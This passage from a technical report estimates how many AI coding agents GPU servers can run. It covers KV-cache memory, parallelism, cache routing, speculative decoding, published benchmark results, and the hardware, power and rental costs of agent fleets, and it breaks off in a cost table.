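Lost space is one reason real fleets run fewer agents than the memory limit allows. Another is that contexts grow as the work goes on, so an operator who fills the memory at the start of a job will run out later. Subagents also need their own caches, and they arrive in bursts. However, agents that start from the same instructions can share the cache for that opening text, which saves memory.

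The formula also counts open agents, including those waiting for tools. If 250 agents fit and 40% of them need the model at once, the server has to handle about 100 active requests. The formula does not show whether the server can handle that many at a useful speed.

### Smaller caches and fewer copies

In August 2026, Ayoub and colleagues tested several ways to raise both limits, using the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 on 16 to 80 H200 GPUs. They based their test requests on the 219 sessions but left out the longest sessions in some tests. Median inputs in the main load tests were around 50,000 tokens, about a quarter of the median in the original sessions, so real programming agents would put more strain on memory than these results suggest.

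The first technique, multi-head latent attention, is built into the model. Most language models store separate sets of numbers, called keys and values, for several "attention heads" in each layer. GLM-5.2 compresses them into one short list of numbers per layer. Ayoub and colleagues calculate that a conventional design with eight sets of keys and values would need about seven times as much memory, and one with 64 sets about 57 times as much. The B300 server in the example would then hold about 35 agents with eight sets, or about 4 with 64 sets, instead of 250.

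Epoch AI estimates that this compression method requires three to four times as much arithmetic for attention during decode. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile because the GPUs' processors have spare time at this stage while they wait for data from memory.

The way operators divide the model among GPUs matters almost as much. The simplest method, tensor parallelism, splits each layer across all the GPUs in a server. GLM-5.2's compressed cache cannot be split in this way, so each of the eight GPUs has to keep a full copy. Ayoub and colleagues measured the effect on cache space for each group of eight H200s:

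| Arrangement | Tokens of context per eight GPUs | Agents with 100,000-token contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism on 8 GPUs | 598,000 | about 6 |
| Expert parallelism over 8 GPUs | 1.77 million | about 18 |
| Expert parallelism over 16 GPUs | 5.2 million | about 52 |

The same eight GPUs thus hold almost nine times as many contexts when they work as half of a 16-GPU group. More room for caches also increases output. In one test with 128 active requests, Ayoub and colleagues raised the number of GPUs assigned to prefill from 8 to 16, and the total from 24 to 32. Output rose by 75%, from 3,233 to 5,647 tokens per second. The median wait for the first token fell from 20.9 to 2.4 seconds, because most caches then fit in GPU memory.

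### Bringing agents back to their saved contexts

A saved cache helps only if the agent's next request reaches the GPU that holds it. With a single GPU this happens automatically. In a large system, a router must track where each context is stored and weigh that against how busy each GPU is. In one of Ayoub and colleagues' tests, cached text could have covered at most 93.9% of the input. With the router, 91.4% of the input was already in GPU memory, or 97% of the maximum.

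In the same study, the first request in a conversation, about 20,000 tokens long, took a median of 7.5 seconds to produce its first token. Later requests, with inputs up to four times as long, took 2.7 seconds. The two groups differed in more than caching, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much caching helps.

Poor routing can waste most of the cache. Quilici and colleagues describe a test of another model, MiniMax M3, in which each GPU kept a separate part of the cache. The system reused 28.8% of the input, although 96% was reusable. When the system sent a session with 300,000 tokens of context to the wrong GPU, that GPU had to process the whole context again.

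Agents also take up GPU memory while they wait, because their caches stay there. *CacheWise* (2026) found that the length of tool calls varies widely, so the system cannot assume that an agent will resume within a few seconds. Zhu and colleagues estimate the ratio of paused agents' memory to active agents' memory by dividing the average pause by the average time the model spends on a request. In their data, tool calls averaged 16.8 seconds per step and generation 11.5 seconds, so if agents wait only for tools, the paused caches would need about one and a half times as much memory as the active ones.

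Paused caches need more memory relative to active ones when people are involved. Zhu and colleagues calculated that keeping paused caches for one minute would let the system reuse 85% of input and would take 0.74 times as much memory as the active caches. Keeping them for an hour would raise reuse to 98.6% but would take five times as much memory as the active caches.

Servers can move a paused agent's cache from the GPUs to ordinary memory, which is slower but larger, and copy it back when the agent resumes. Ayoub and colleagues tested this on 24 GPUs. With 32 active requests, output rose by 13% and the median wait for the first token fell by 32%. With 128 requests, output rose from about 950 to 2,776 tokens per second, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the two runs completed somewhat different sets of requests.

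In a second test, Ayoub and colleagues imitated agents that pause by running up to 400 conversations on 32 GPUs, with pauses as long as those in the recorded sessions. At the highest load, the contexts needed 5.6 times the space the GPUs had for them. The median wait for the first token was 22 seconds with ordinary memory in use and 125 seconds without it. An unattended agent can wait 22 seconds, though a person at a keyboard would find that slow.

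A controlled comparison explains the large difference. Copying a lost context back from ordinary memory took about 59 milliseconds, while recomputing one, around 45,000 tokens, took nearly six seconds once the GPUs got to it. With 97 other requests in the queue, the typical wait grew to 59 seconds and total output fell by 78%, a sudden collapse that overloaded desktops also suffer.

Ordinary memory made no difference when the caches already fit on the GPUs. In a 64-GPU test, the system copied about 5 terabytes of cache to ordinary memory and never read any of it back.

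### Separate GPUs for prefill and decode

Prefill and decode slow each other down when they share GPUs. While a GPU processes a long new input, agents that are already generating output have to wait. One remedy is to split the input into pieces and process one alongside each decode step, which uses computing capacity that decode leaves idle. Another is to alternate between prefill and decode. Quilici and colleagues report that guaranteeing regular turns for decode raised output by 141% in one system and almost eliminated the longest gaps between tokens, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

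Large installations can avoid the conflict by giving each stage its own GPUs. One pool processes the input and sends the finished cache over the network to a second pool, which writes the output. Ayoub and colleagues used 48 GPUs for prefill and 16 for decode. When they doubled the load from 64 to 128 active requests, output rose 71%, from 3,679 to 6,281 tokens per second. The median time between an agent's tokens rose only from 15.5 to 19.1 milliseconds.

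The test did not include the same load on 64 GPUs without the split, so it does not show how much separation itself contributes. It does show why hardware needs grow more slowly than the number of agents. The same 64 GPUs handled twice as many requests, and each request received its tokens about a fifth more slowly.

Separate pools also let an operator buy more GPUs for whichever stage is short of them. Input made up 98.6% of the tokens in this test, counting cached ones, so prefill got most of the GPUs. Adding 16 GPUs for decode, for 80 in total, raised output by another 21%. Dividing the original 64 GPUs evenly between the two stages gave 8% more output than the three-to-one split but a longer wait for the first token. Sudden bursts of requests still cause delays with either split. With 128 requests on the three-to-one split, the median wait was 2.2 seconds, but the slowest tenth of requests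 waited nearly 16 seconds or longer.

### Speculative decoding with many agents

Speculative decoding, in which the model checks several predicted tokens in one pass, also helps when many agents share the GPUs. GLM-5.2 has a built-in component that predicts up to three tokens ahead. In Ayoub and colleagues' tests, the first prediction was right about 80% of the time, the second 65% and the third 52%. Counting the token the model would have written anyway, each step produced nearly three tokens.

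Checking several tokens at once in a mixture-of-experts model can require reading more weights, because the tokens may need different experts. But reading weights takes up only part of the time in each step, and *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) found that estimates of the speedup based only on the amount of weights read are too pessimistic, at least for a single request. The error was small for a model with a few large experts and much larger for one with many small experts.

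Ayoub and colleagues compared 32 GPUs with and without speculative decoding:

| Active requests | Tokens per second for each, without | Tokens per second for each, with | Total output, without | Total output, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 28.7 | 51.5 | 1,145 | 2,159 |
| 64 | 25.9 | 45.1 | 2,178 | 3,788 |
| 128 | 21.6 | 35.0 | 3,505 | 5,647 |

The speed target was 30 tokens per second for each request. With speculative decoding, the GPUs met the target at 128 requests, the highest number tested. Without speculative decoding, they met it only at 16. This eightfold difference in capacity depends heavily on the target. At 32 requests, the GPUs without speculative decoding missed it by only 1.3 tokens per second. If the target had been 25, they would have handled 64 requests, and the measured difference would have been twofold.

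Total output, a steadier measure, rose with speculative decoding by 89% at 32 requests, 74% at 64 and 61% at 128. As Epoch AI's model predicts, the gain shrinks as the load grows, because larger batches leave less spare computing capacity for checking predicted tokens. Speculative decoding also does not speed up prefill, and the wait for the first token was slightly longer with it.

The gains from these techniques add up. Ayoub and colleagues compared 32 GPUs that used both speculative decoding and ordinary memory for caches with 48 GPUs that used neither. The smaller system produced 54% more output, but its median wait for the first token was 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 for the larger one. An estimate of a fleet's hardware that assumes the wrong software can therefore be off by a factor of two or more.

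The 128 requests in these tests were active all the time. If each agent uses the model 40% of the time, as in Zhu and colleagues' data, 32 H200s could serve about 300 agents at 30 tokens per second or more. This estimate assumes contexts of around 50,000 tokens and enough memory for the paused agents' caches.

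## Measured numbers of agents per GPU

The estimate of 300 agents on 32 H200s works out to about nine agents per GPU. Published measurements range from one agent per GPU to more than 57. The tests differed in model, chip, context length, required speed and what they counted as an agent. Estimating a fleet's size from its GPUs requires knowing which of these conditions apply.

### One test on a new rack and an older server

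In June 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-AgentPerf, which measures how many coding agents a system can serve at a given speed. The test replays the company's recordings of agents fixing problems in public code repositories. Each simulated agent sends a recorded request, waits for the model's reply, pauses briefly as if a tool were running, and sends the next request. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) gives a mean input of about 27,000 tokens per request, with a range from 5,000 to 131,000, and sessions of up to 200 turns.

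To meet the speed target, three quarters of requests must receive their output at or above a set speed, and 95% of requests must receive their first token within a set time, which is 10 seconds at the most lenient level. The test software doubles the number of agents until the system misses the target. It then tries numbers between the last success and the first failure until it finds the highest one that passes.

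The first results were for DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA reports these figures for a target of 30 tokens per second:

| System | Agents per GPU | Agents per megawatt of GPU-only power |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs | 57.5 | 61,400 |
| H200 | 1.4 | 2,600 |

At these rates, a full rack would serve about 4,100 agents and a server with eight H200s about 11. GPU-only power covers the GPUs and their memory but excludes other processors, networking and cooling. The two columns imply that each GPU drew about 940 watts in the rack and 540 watts in the H200 system. Because of this difference, the rack served 41 times as many agents per GPU but only 24 times as many per megawatt.

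Only part of this lead comes from the chips. Nvidia tuned the software for the GB300 rack and submitted the settings, whereas Artificial Analysis configured the H200s itself, so it warns that the H200 may have more room for improvement. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also a poor fit for the H200 because its weights take up about 800 GB of the 1,128 GB of memory in an eight-GPU server, which leaves room for few contexts.

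*NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports 3,551 agents per megawatt for AMD's MI355X and 91,507 for the GB300 rack, both at 20 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis had configured the AMD system too. Two months later, Quilici and colleagues found that the MI355X was close to Nvidia's B200 in output per dollar on the same model. The AMD chip had not changed, so much of the 26-fold gap in June probably came from immature software and the rack's larger group of linked GPUs.

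The count also depends on the speed target. Nvidia lists launch targets of 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second, while Artificial Analysis lists 20, 60 and 180, so the figure of 57.5 agents applies only to a target of 30. Callahan's figure for the same rack at 20 tokens per second is 49% higher. Callahan's article is trade press and a weaker source than the other two, but its figure is plausible, because a rack with the same total output can serve 50% more agents if each needs a third fewer tokens per second.

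Artificial Analysis has since changed its method. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes tests at a fixed series of agent numbers, and the company now publishes a curve of total tokens per second against the speed each request gets, instead of one maximum number of agents. It has also added newer models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The headline chart in *AA-AgentPerf* shows throughput per megawatt for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The headline results therefore don't directly update the June agent counts, which were measured on software that is now six months old.

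### Newer chips and larger groups of GPUs

More recent figures come from AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research company, released in August 2026. It replays recorded Claude Code sessions at increasing loads. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Tutorial* lists the range of loads that testers tried on each system up to late November. The table gives the largest number of simultaneous sessions for four models:

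| Hardware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 28 | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| H200 | 128 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| B200 | 576 | 256 | 64 | 96 |
| B300 | 3,584 | 576 | 48 | 70 |
| GB300 rack | 10,888 | 2,626 | 264 | 336 |

These are the highest loads tested, and systems did not have to meet a speed target at those loads. Testers have little reason to go far beyond the point where more sessions stop raising output, so the numbers are a rough guide to what each system can handle. SemiAnalysis' list also leaves out the number of GPUs, and some entries cover several servers. For example, Kimi K3 does not fit on one B200 server, so its 96 sessions must have run on at least two.

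Even with these limits, the table shows a large difference between generations. The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200, B300 and GB300 to the newer Blackwell generation. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, testers went no higher than 16 sessions on H200s but reached hundreds on Blackwell servers. The GB300 rack ran up to 10,888 sessions of V4.1 Flash, or about 150 per GPU if the test used all 72 GPUs. Tests on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, reached 15,800 sessions.

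Some of the gap between GPU generations exists because engineers have tuned software more for some chips than for others. NVIDIA reports that on AgentX the GB300 rack delivers up to 15 times as much throughput per megawatt as H200s with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the poor performance of Hopper chips, such as the H200, with K3 to the model's very large size and the lack of the specially tuned code that Hopper needs to run it. An operator with older chips would have to write that code or choose a model with better support.

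The benefit of a larger linked group also depends on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro gains from pooling requests across many linked GPUs, and Nvidia's racks gave its most competitive results on that model. But with MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers delivered more for the same total cost than racks with the same generation of chips. The program that directs requests to GPUs could become a bottleneck in the racks, and engineers had not yet tuned the model's code for large groups.

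Operators can also run thousands of agents on older chips if they have enough of them. *How llm-d makes the most of the hardware you already have* (Hess, September 2026) describes a deployment of GLM-5.2 by IBM Research and Red Hat on 544 H100s, in 68 servers with eight GPUs each. At 8 bits per parameter, the model is too large for one server, so the team spread it across servers and used separate GPUs for prefill and decode.

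The IBM and Red Hat team tested the system with 2,000 to 3,000 coding agents at once. The team considered 2,500 a comfortable load, which is 4.6 agents per GPU. Even at 3,000 agents, or 5.5 per GPU, the system never had to interrupt a request to free memory. Peak output across the team's benchmarks was over 6.6 million tokens per minute. If that peak came with all 3,000 agents running, each received about 37 tokens per second.

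This result is especially useful for judging fleets because the team measured thousands of agents instead of scaling up a result from one server. The system also served IBM's internal work. But the team included developers of llm-d, the software it ran on. In one benchmark, a more exact method of finding each agent's saved context raised throughput by 79%. An operator using the same GPUs with the simpler method could expect to run far fewer agents.

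### What counts as one agent

A simulated agent in AA-AgentPerf pauses for about one second after a typical tool call and never for more than five seconds. When it finishes one session, it begins another. Its median reply is about 150 tokens, which takes five seconds at 30 tokens per second. It therefore uses the model more than 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for the working agents in Zhu and colleagues' recordings.

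A system handling the same number of active requests could therefore support about twice as many real agents. However, their contexts are usually several times as long as the 27,000 tokens in AA-AgentPerf, so each agent takes up more memory. The net effect depends on whether the system runs short of memory or processing speed first.

AgentX counts a whole Claude Code session as one agent, including its pauses and any subagents it starts. The median pause between turns is 3.84 seconds, and the replay software caps pauses at five minutes. About 44% of the sessions start at least one subagent.

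Quilici and colleagues ran 384 such sessions on eight B300s with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 48 per GPU. Across the tests of this model, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input, and one in ten had more than 272,000. The number of sessions per GPU is close to the 57.5 agents per GPU in AA-AgentPerf, although the contexts were much longer. The pauses and the lack of a speed target help explain this.

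Eight B200s ran 196 sessions under otherwise identical settings, or about 25 per GPU. A B300 has 50% more memory than a B200, and the model's weights take up the same space on both, so all the extra memory is available for contexts. The B200s had room for about 22 million tokens of context, half as many as the B300s. At 196 sessions, the B200s already had to fetch nearly 20% of their input from the servers' ordinary memory.

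With no speed target, some agents may wait a long time at these loads. Quilici and colleagues write that when people are waiting, a service normally delivers the first token within five seconds for 90% of requests. They put the limit for such use at five to ten seconds, but consider slower systems useful for batch work and very long agent runs. An unattended fleet is that kind of use, so its operator can load the hardware more heavily than a commercial provider would.

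Ayoub and colleagues provide the strictest count, because the simulated clients in their load tests never pause. On 64 H200s, each of 128 clients received 36.6 tokens per second from GLM-5.2, counting the time spent waiting. That is two active requests per GPU. If each agent uses the model 40% of the time, this is equivalent to five agents per GPU, close to the IBM and Red Hat result on H100s. This was the highest load in that test, so the same GPUs may be able to serve more.

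### Long contexts without reuse

A test by the Chinese cloud company DaoCloud shows what long inputs do when the system cannot reuse earlier work. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* describes how the company ran a 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 on 24 B300s, with 16 GPUs for prefill and eight for decode. On average, requests had to receive their first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 50 tokens per second. The number of simultaneous requests that met these limits fell steeply with the length of the input:

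| Input tokens per request | Simultaneous requests | Requests per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | about 700 | 29 |
| 16,000 | about 300 | 12.5 |
| 256,000 | about 25 | 1 |

An input 32 times as long reduced the number of requests 28-fold, almost in proportion, because of prefill. DaoCloud used random text, so the GPUs had to process every input from the beginning. They can process a limited number of new tokens per second, so doubling the input length halves the number of requests they can accept per second. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 20 seconds at the required speed regardless of input length, so the number of open requests also halves.

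Coding agents are far from this worst case, because they reuse more than 90% of their input in most turns. An agent with a context of 100,000 tokens may add only 1,000 new tokens, so its prefill resembles that of a request with a short input. It still needs memory for the whole context. By the memory formula, one B300 server with 4-bit weights can hold at most about 335 contexts of that length, so DaoCloud's eight decode GPUs could not have held 700.

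The results for 8,000 and 256,000 tokens therefore apply to two kinds of fleet. An operator can run many agents that keep returning to the same long context if the system saves their caches. Saved caches help little when agents read a new long document at every step, so the operator may need close to one GPU per agent.

### Large and small models on ordinary servers

imec's test from July 2026, which found that a DGX Spark could handle one or two agents, also covered three data-center systems. Claude Code worked through the same 64 programming tasks on each, with different numbers of tasks running in parallel. imec used settings that others had published for each model and did little further tuning:

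| Model | Hardware | Sessions at a comfortable speed | Per GPU | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one H200 | 32 | 32 | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | four H200s | 32 | 8 | 41.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | eight B200s | 8 at most | 1 | 63.3% |

With 48 sessions, the two smaller models took about twice as long per task as Claude Code with Opus 4.8. With only eight sessions, GLM-5.2 took three times as long as Claude Code, and imec describes even eight as "pushing it." At 16 sessions, the GLM server was near its maximum output of about 175 tokens per second, or 11 per session.

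imec's sessions were somewhat lighter than continuous use of the model. Each worker also had to set up the task's software beforehand and test the finished code afterwards, and it sent the model no requests during those stages. The number of sessions using the GPUs at any moment was therefore lower than the number in the table.

Success rates matter as much as the number of agents per GPU. At each system's most cost-efficient load, one H200 running the small Qwen model attempted all 64 tasks in 28 minutes, while eight B200s running GLM-5.2 took 101 minutes. Per GPU, the small model solved many more tasks in the same time. But the tasks it failed were probably the harder ones, and running more copies of a weak agent may not solve them. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.8.

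How many agents a model can serve depends on more than its size. DeepSeek V4 Pro has twice as many parameters as GLM-5.3, yet AgentX testers ran up to 576 sessions of it on B300s and only 48 of GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's cache design and the work engineers have put into its software are likely reasons. An outsider who knows only that an operator has eight B300s and uses "a large open-weight model" could therefore misjudge the fleet's size by a factor of ten.

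### How much tuning changes the result

For large models, the lowest count is imec's one session per GPU and the highest is Nvidia's 57.5 agents per GPU. Both come from Blackwell GPUs, so chip generation explains little of the gap. SemiAnalysis ran about 25 sessions per GPU on the B200, the chip that imec used, with a larger model and long contexts. The tests differed in their models, their tolerance for delay, and the effort that went into the software.

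The cloud company Lambda also tested GLM-5.2 on the same type of B200 server, running 32 simultaneous requests, each with about 8,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Each request received 45 tokens per second, for a total of 1,454, about eight times imec's maximum. This comparison gives a better idea of the effect of settings, although part of the difference is due to Lambda's requests being shorter and simpler than a coding agent's.

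imec's settings probably account for another part. imec ran GLM-5.2 with tensor parallelism, which leaves the least room for its caches. imec also suspects that speculative decoding, which helps with a few sessions, slowed the server down with many. The two smaller models had a different problem. Their total output collapsed when imec went beyond 48 to 64 sessions, and imec attributes this to default settings for dividing the GPUs' time and memory between prefill and decode.

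DaoCloud's engineers initially had a problem of this kind with inputs of 16,000 tokens. Each output token took almost 40 milliseconds, twice the limit they had set. They found that a request arriving from the prefill GPUs had only one token to be processed in its first step, while each request already in progress had several predicted tokens to be checked. This mixture made the software use a slower path. Padding the new requests to match the others in length cut the time per output token to 22 milliseconds, and further changes reduced it to 17.

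Without that work, the same 24 GPUs would have missed the speed target at this load. DaoCloud also found a fault that a short test would not have revealed. The software kept a list that it never cleared, so its use of ordinary memory grew steadily from about 721 to 800 gigabytes over tens of hours. An operator who wants to run a fleet for weeks has to notice and fix such faults or restart the servers regularly.

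Some faults are much worse than a slow start. Quilici and colleagues describe a fault in AMD's own software that, with 48 sessions running, let the system reuse only 5.6% of its input. The system found the saved text but discarded most of it because a small part of the cache was missing. After a correction, it reused 96%. In a test of LMCache, a program that stores caches outside the GPUs, 32 simultaneous sessions stopped completely after 28 requests because each request had reserved some memory and was waiting for more.

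Less skilled operators benefit from these repairs, because most of the software is open source and everyone gets the repairs in the next release. DaoCloud published its full set of commands. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists 147 tested setups, each with the command that starts it. A GB300 setup for V4.1 Flash uses only public software and four of the rack's 72 GPUs, so an operator can copy it without a whole rack. Several setups for Vera Rubin, however, depend on Nvidia changes that are not public.

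Published settings do the most to narrow the gap between novice and expert operators when the operators run popular models on recent Nvidia chips. The settings help less with older or mixed hardware. An operator can't use them to work out what to do when contexts are longer than those tested, or when a router starts sending agents to the wrong GPUs.

### Figures for skilled operators and novices

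The main measurements compare as follows. "Expert" means that the hardware's maker or a specialist team tuned the system, and "basic" means settings close to published defaults.

| Source | Model and hardware | Agents or requests per GPU | Input length | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 rack | 57.5 | mean 27,000 | Expert |
| Quilici and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight B300s | 48 | median 88,000 | Expert, no speed target |
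| vLLM | GLM-5.2, 24 B300s | 29 to 1 | 8,000 to 256,000, no reuse | Expert |
| Hess | GLM-5.2, 544 H100s | 4.6 to 5.5 | long, mostly reused | Expert |
| Ayoub and colleagues | GLM-5.2, 64 H200s | 2, always active | median around 50,000 | Expert |
| NVIDIA | DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200s | 1.4 | mean 27,000 | By Artificial Analysis, not the maker |
| imec | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one H200 | 32 | real coding tasks | Basic |
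| imec | DeepSeek V4 Flash, four H200s | 8 | real coding tasks | Basic |
| imec | GLM-5.2, eight B200s | 1 | real coding tasks | Basic |

A skilled operator with Blackwell GPUs can reasonably expect to run about 50 agents per GPU if the software supports the model well, as it does DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the agents reuse most of their context. The same operator should expect fewer with GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3. The 48 sessions that testers ran on B300s come to six per GPU if they used one eight-GPU server. On H100s and H200s, the best-supported figure for a large model is about five agents per GPU, because it comes from a fleet of thousands.

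A novice who follows a published recipe for a large model can plan on one agent per GPU at first, and perhaps two after tuning, since imec expects that adjusting the settings can sometimes double capacity. A mid-sized model such as DeepSeek V4 Flash supports about eight agents per GPU, and a small one about 30. A novice who needs many agents quickly therefore has a strong reason to use a small model, even though it will fail more often.

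All these figures assume that the hardware is close to fully loaded. An operator who wants only ten agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro cannot run them on a fifth of a GPU, because the weights alone require at least three B300s, and in practice usually four or eight.

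## GPUs, power and cost for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents

Dividing the number of agents by the number each GPU can serve gives a first estimate of how many GPUs a fleet needs. Nvidia's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro in a GB300 rack was 57.5 agents per GPU, so 1,000 agents need about 17 GPUs. At IBM and Red Hat's comfortable load of 4.6 agents per H100 with GLM-5.2, they need about 220 H100s. At the 1.4 agents per GPU that Artificial Analysis measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s, they need about 710 H200s.

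The GB300 rack served 61,400 agents per megawatt of GPU power, so 1,000 agents account for about 16 kilowatts (kW). On H200s, at 2,600 agents per megawatt, they account for 385 kW.

Both estimates are too low for a real fleet. An operator has to buy or rent whole machines, and those machines use electricity for much more than their GPUs.

### Why 100 agents need a full server

A fleet of any size running DeepSeek V4 Pro needs enough GPU memory to hold the model's weights, which take up about 800 GB at 4 bits. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 GB of memory for an H200 and 180 GB for a B200, so the weights alone nearly fill six H200s or five B200s, leaving little room for the agents' context. Servers with these GPUs normally have eight of them, so the practical minimum is eight.

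A single agent therefore needs the same hardware as 100 agents. A server with eight B300s ran 384 sessions of the same model, so 100 agents would leave most of its capacity unused.

The minimum for the GB300 figure is even higher. The figure of 57.5 agents per GPU comes from a full rack, which serves about 4,100 agents and can pool their requests across 72 linked GPUs. Seventeen of those GPUs could hold the model on their own, but they would pool fewer requests and probably serve fewer agents per GPU.

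In the table below, the number before each arrow is the result of simple division. The number after it is the GPU count in whole racks or servers, in groups of four for V4 Flash, or in single GPUs for the small Qwen model. The last three rows use imec's results with basic settings.

| Model and hardware | Agents per GPU | GPUs for 100 agents | GPUs for 1,000 agents | GPUs for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
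| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 racks | 57.5 | 1.7 → 72 | 17 → 72 | 174 → 216 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, B300 servers | 48 | 2.1 → 8 | 21 → 24 | 208 → 216 |
| GLM-5.2, H100 servers | 4.6 | 22 → 24 | 217 → 224 | 2,174 → 2,176 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200 servers | 1.4 | 71 → 72 | 714 → 720 | 7,143 → 7,144 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, single H200s, basic | 32 | 3.1 → 4 | 31 → 32 | 313 → 313 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, groups of four H200s, basic | 8 | 12.5 → 16 | 125 → 128 | 1,250 → 1,252 |
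| GLM-5.2, B200 servers, basic | 1 | 100 → 104 | 1,000 → 1,000 | 10,000 → 10,000 |

A fleet of 100 agents needs one B300 server, 1,000 agents need three, and 10,000 need 27. Most of the savings from sharing come while the first server fills up. After that, the hardware needed grows almost in proportion to the fleet, unless the operator links more GPUs together and pools their work.

For 10,000 agents, the highest figure in the table is 46 times the lowest. The highest, 10,000 B200s, uses imec's figure of one agent per GPU, which is realistic for a first server but less so for larger fleets. An operator is unlikely to run 10,000 agents this way, because it would take two and a half times as many GPUs as Mistral used to train Large 4, and anyone who could pay for them could also pay engineers to tune the software.

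A fleet of 100 agents might need four H100 servers instead of the three in the table. IBM and Red Hat measured their density on 544 GPUs, and with only three servers, duplicate copies of parts of the model would take up a larger share of the memory.

### From GPU power to site power

Site power includes processors, network equipment, fans or pumps, power conversion and cooling. A GB300 rack draws roughly 130 to 140 kW at full load. In Nvidia's test, the rack's 72 GPUs drew about 940 watts each, or 68 kW in total, which is about half the rack's full-load power.

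Part of the difference is the rack's other equipment. The rest is margin, because Nvidia allows each of these GPUs up to 1,400 watts. At the 940 watts per GPU that Nvidia measured, the whole rack would draw about 100 kW.

Nvidia gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for servers with eight H100s or H200s. Its B200 and B300 servers draw up to about 14 kW. Cooling and electrical losses add 10 to 20% in efficient new data centers, and 50% or more in older or smaller ones. The estimates here assume 30%.

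For 1,000 agents on H200s, the steps are:

90 servers × 10.2 kW = 918 kW

918 kW × 1.3 = about 1,190 kW

That is three times the GPU-only figure of 385 kW. Each row in the next table is calculated the same way, with 135 kW for a GB300 rack.

| Model and hardware | Site power, 100 agents | Site power, 1,000 agents | Site power, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 racks | 176 kW | 176 kW | 530 kW |
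| DeepSeek V4 Pro, B300 servers | 18 kW | 55 kW | 490 kW |
| GLM-5.2, H100 servers | 40 kW | 370 kW | 3.6 MW |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200 servers | 120 kW | 1.2 MW | 11.8 MW |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, H200s, basic | 7 kW | 53 kW | 530 kW |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, H200s, basic | 27 kW | 210 kW | 2.1 MW |
| GLM-5.2, B200 servers, basic | 240 kW | 2.3 MW | 23 MW |

These power figures are upper limits, calculated with every machine drawing its maximum. A GB300 rack with only 100 agents would draw much less than 176 kW. Judging by the GPU readings, actual power even under load is probably about an eighth lower for the H200s and a quarter lower for the GB300s.

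SemiAnalysis runs its AgentX tests on more than 1,000 chips of many types. Quilici and colleagues put the installation's continuous power at about 2 megawatts, or roughly 2 kW per chip. This is a rough check on the method above, which gives 1.7 kW for an H200 and 2.4 kW for a GB300 GPU.

### Processors for the agents' tools

Benchmarks such as AA-AgentPerf and AgentX replace tool use with pauses, so their results leave out the CPUs that run the tools. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) expects agents' tool use to increase demand for both CPUs and memory.

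Executives at AMD and Intel have both cited talk of data centers moving from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for each GPU, according to *科技行业：2027年AI增长能见度上升 AI智能体进一步推动CPU／存储需求* (王, 2026), a note for the broker BOCOM International. Both companies sell CPUs, so they have an interest in that forecast.

As GPUs improve, running the agents' tools takes a larger share of a fleet's power. For a rough estimate, suppose each agent gets four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory. An ordinary server with 256 virtual processors could then run the tools of 64 agents and might draw 800 watts. A fleet of 1,000 agents would need 16 such servers, drawing about 13 kW. That is nearly as much as the 16 kW that the GPUs alone would draw for 1,000 agents in a GB300 rack.

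Heavier tools would require more servers and power. Alibaba Cloud allowed 32 processors per task in its command-line benchmark. At that rate, a server could hold the tools of only eight agents, so 1,000 agents would need 125 servers and 100 kW. Most fleets would need less, because many tools spend their time waiting for a website or a file and can share processors. A fleet that searches the web needs few processors, but one that compiles and tests large programs may need more than the benchmark's 32 per task.

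### Buying and renting the GPUs

imec priced its coding tests with advertised rates from July 2026. One H200 took 28 minutes to attempt 64 tasks, at a rental cost of $1.62, which works out to about $3.48 per GPU-hour. The same calculation gives $5.29 for a B200.

For owned hardware, imec spread the purchase price over five years, or 43,800 hours. Its figure of $0.43 for the same 28 minutes implies $0.92 per hour, or about $40,000 per H200 over that period. The same calculation gives about $45,000 for a B200, or $360,000 for a server with eight.

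Prices for the other chips are less certain. The BOCOM International note assumes an average of $59,000 for each GPU in Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, at its launch in 2026. A B300 or GB300 GPU probably costs between that and the B200's $45,000, so a 72-GPU rack would cost $3.2 million to $4.2 million, or somewhat more. The table uses the B200's rent for the B300 and GB300, which is probably too low, and the H200's prices for the H100, which are probably too high.

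| Model and hardware for 1,000 agents | Purchase price | Rent per hour | Rent per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, one GB300 rack | $3.2–4.2 million | $380 | $0.38 |
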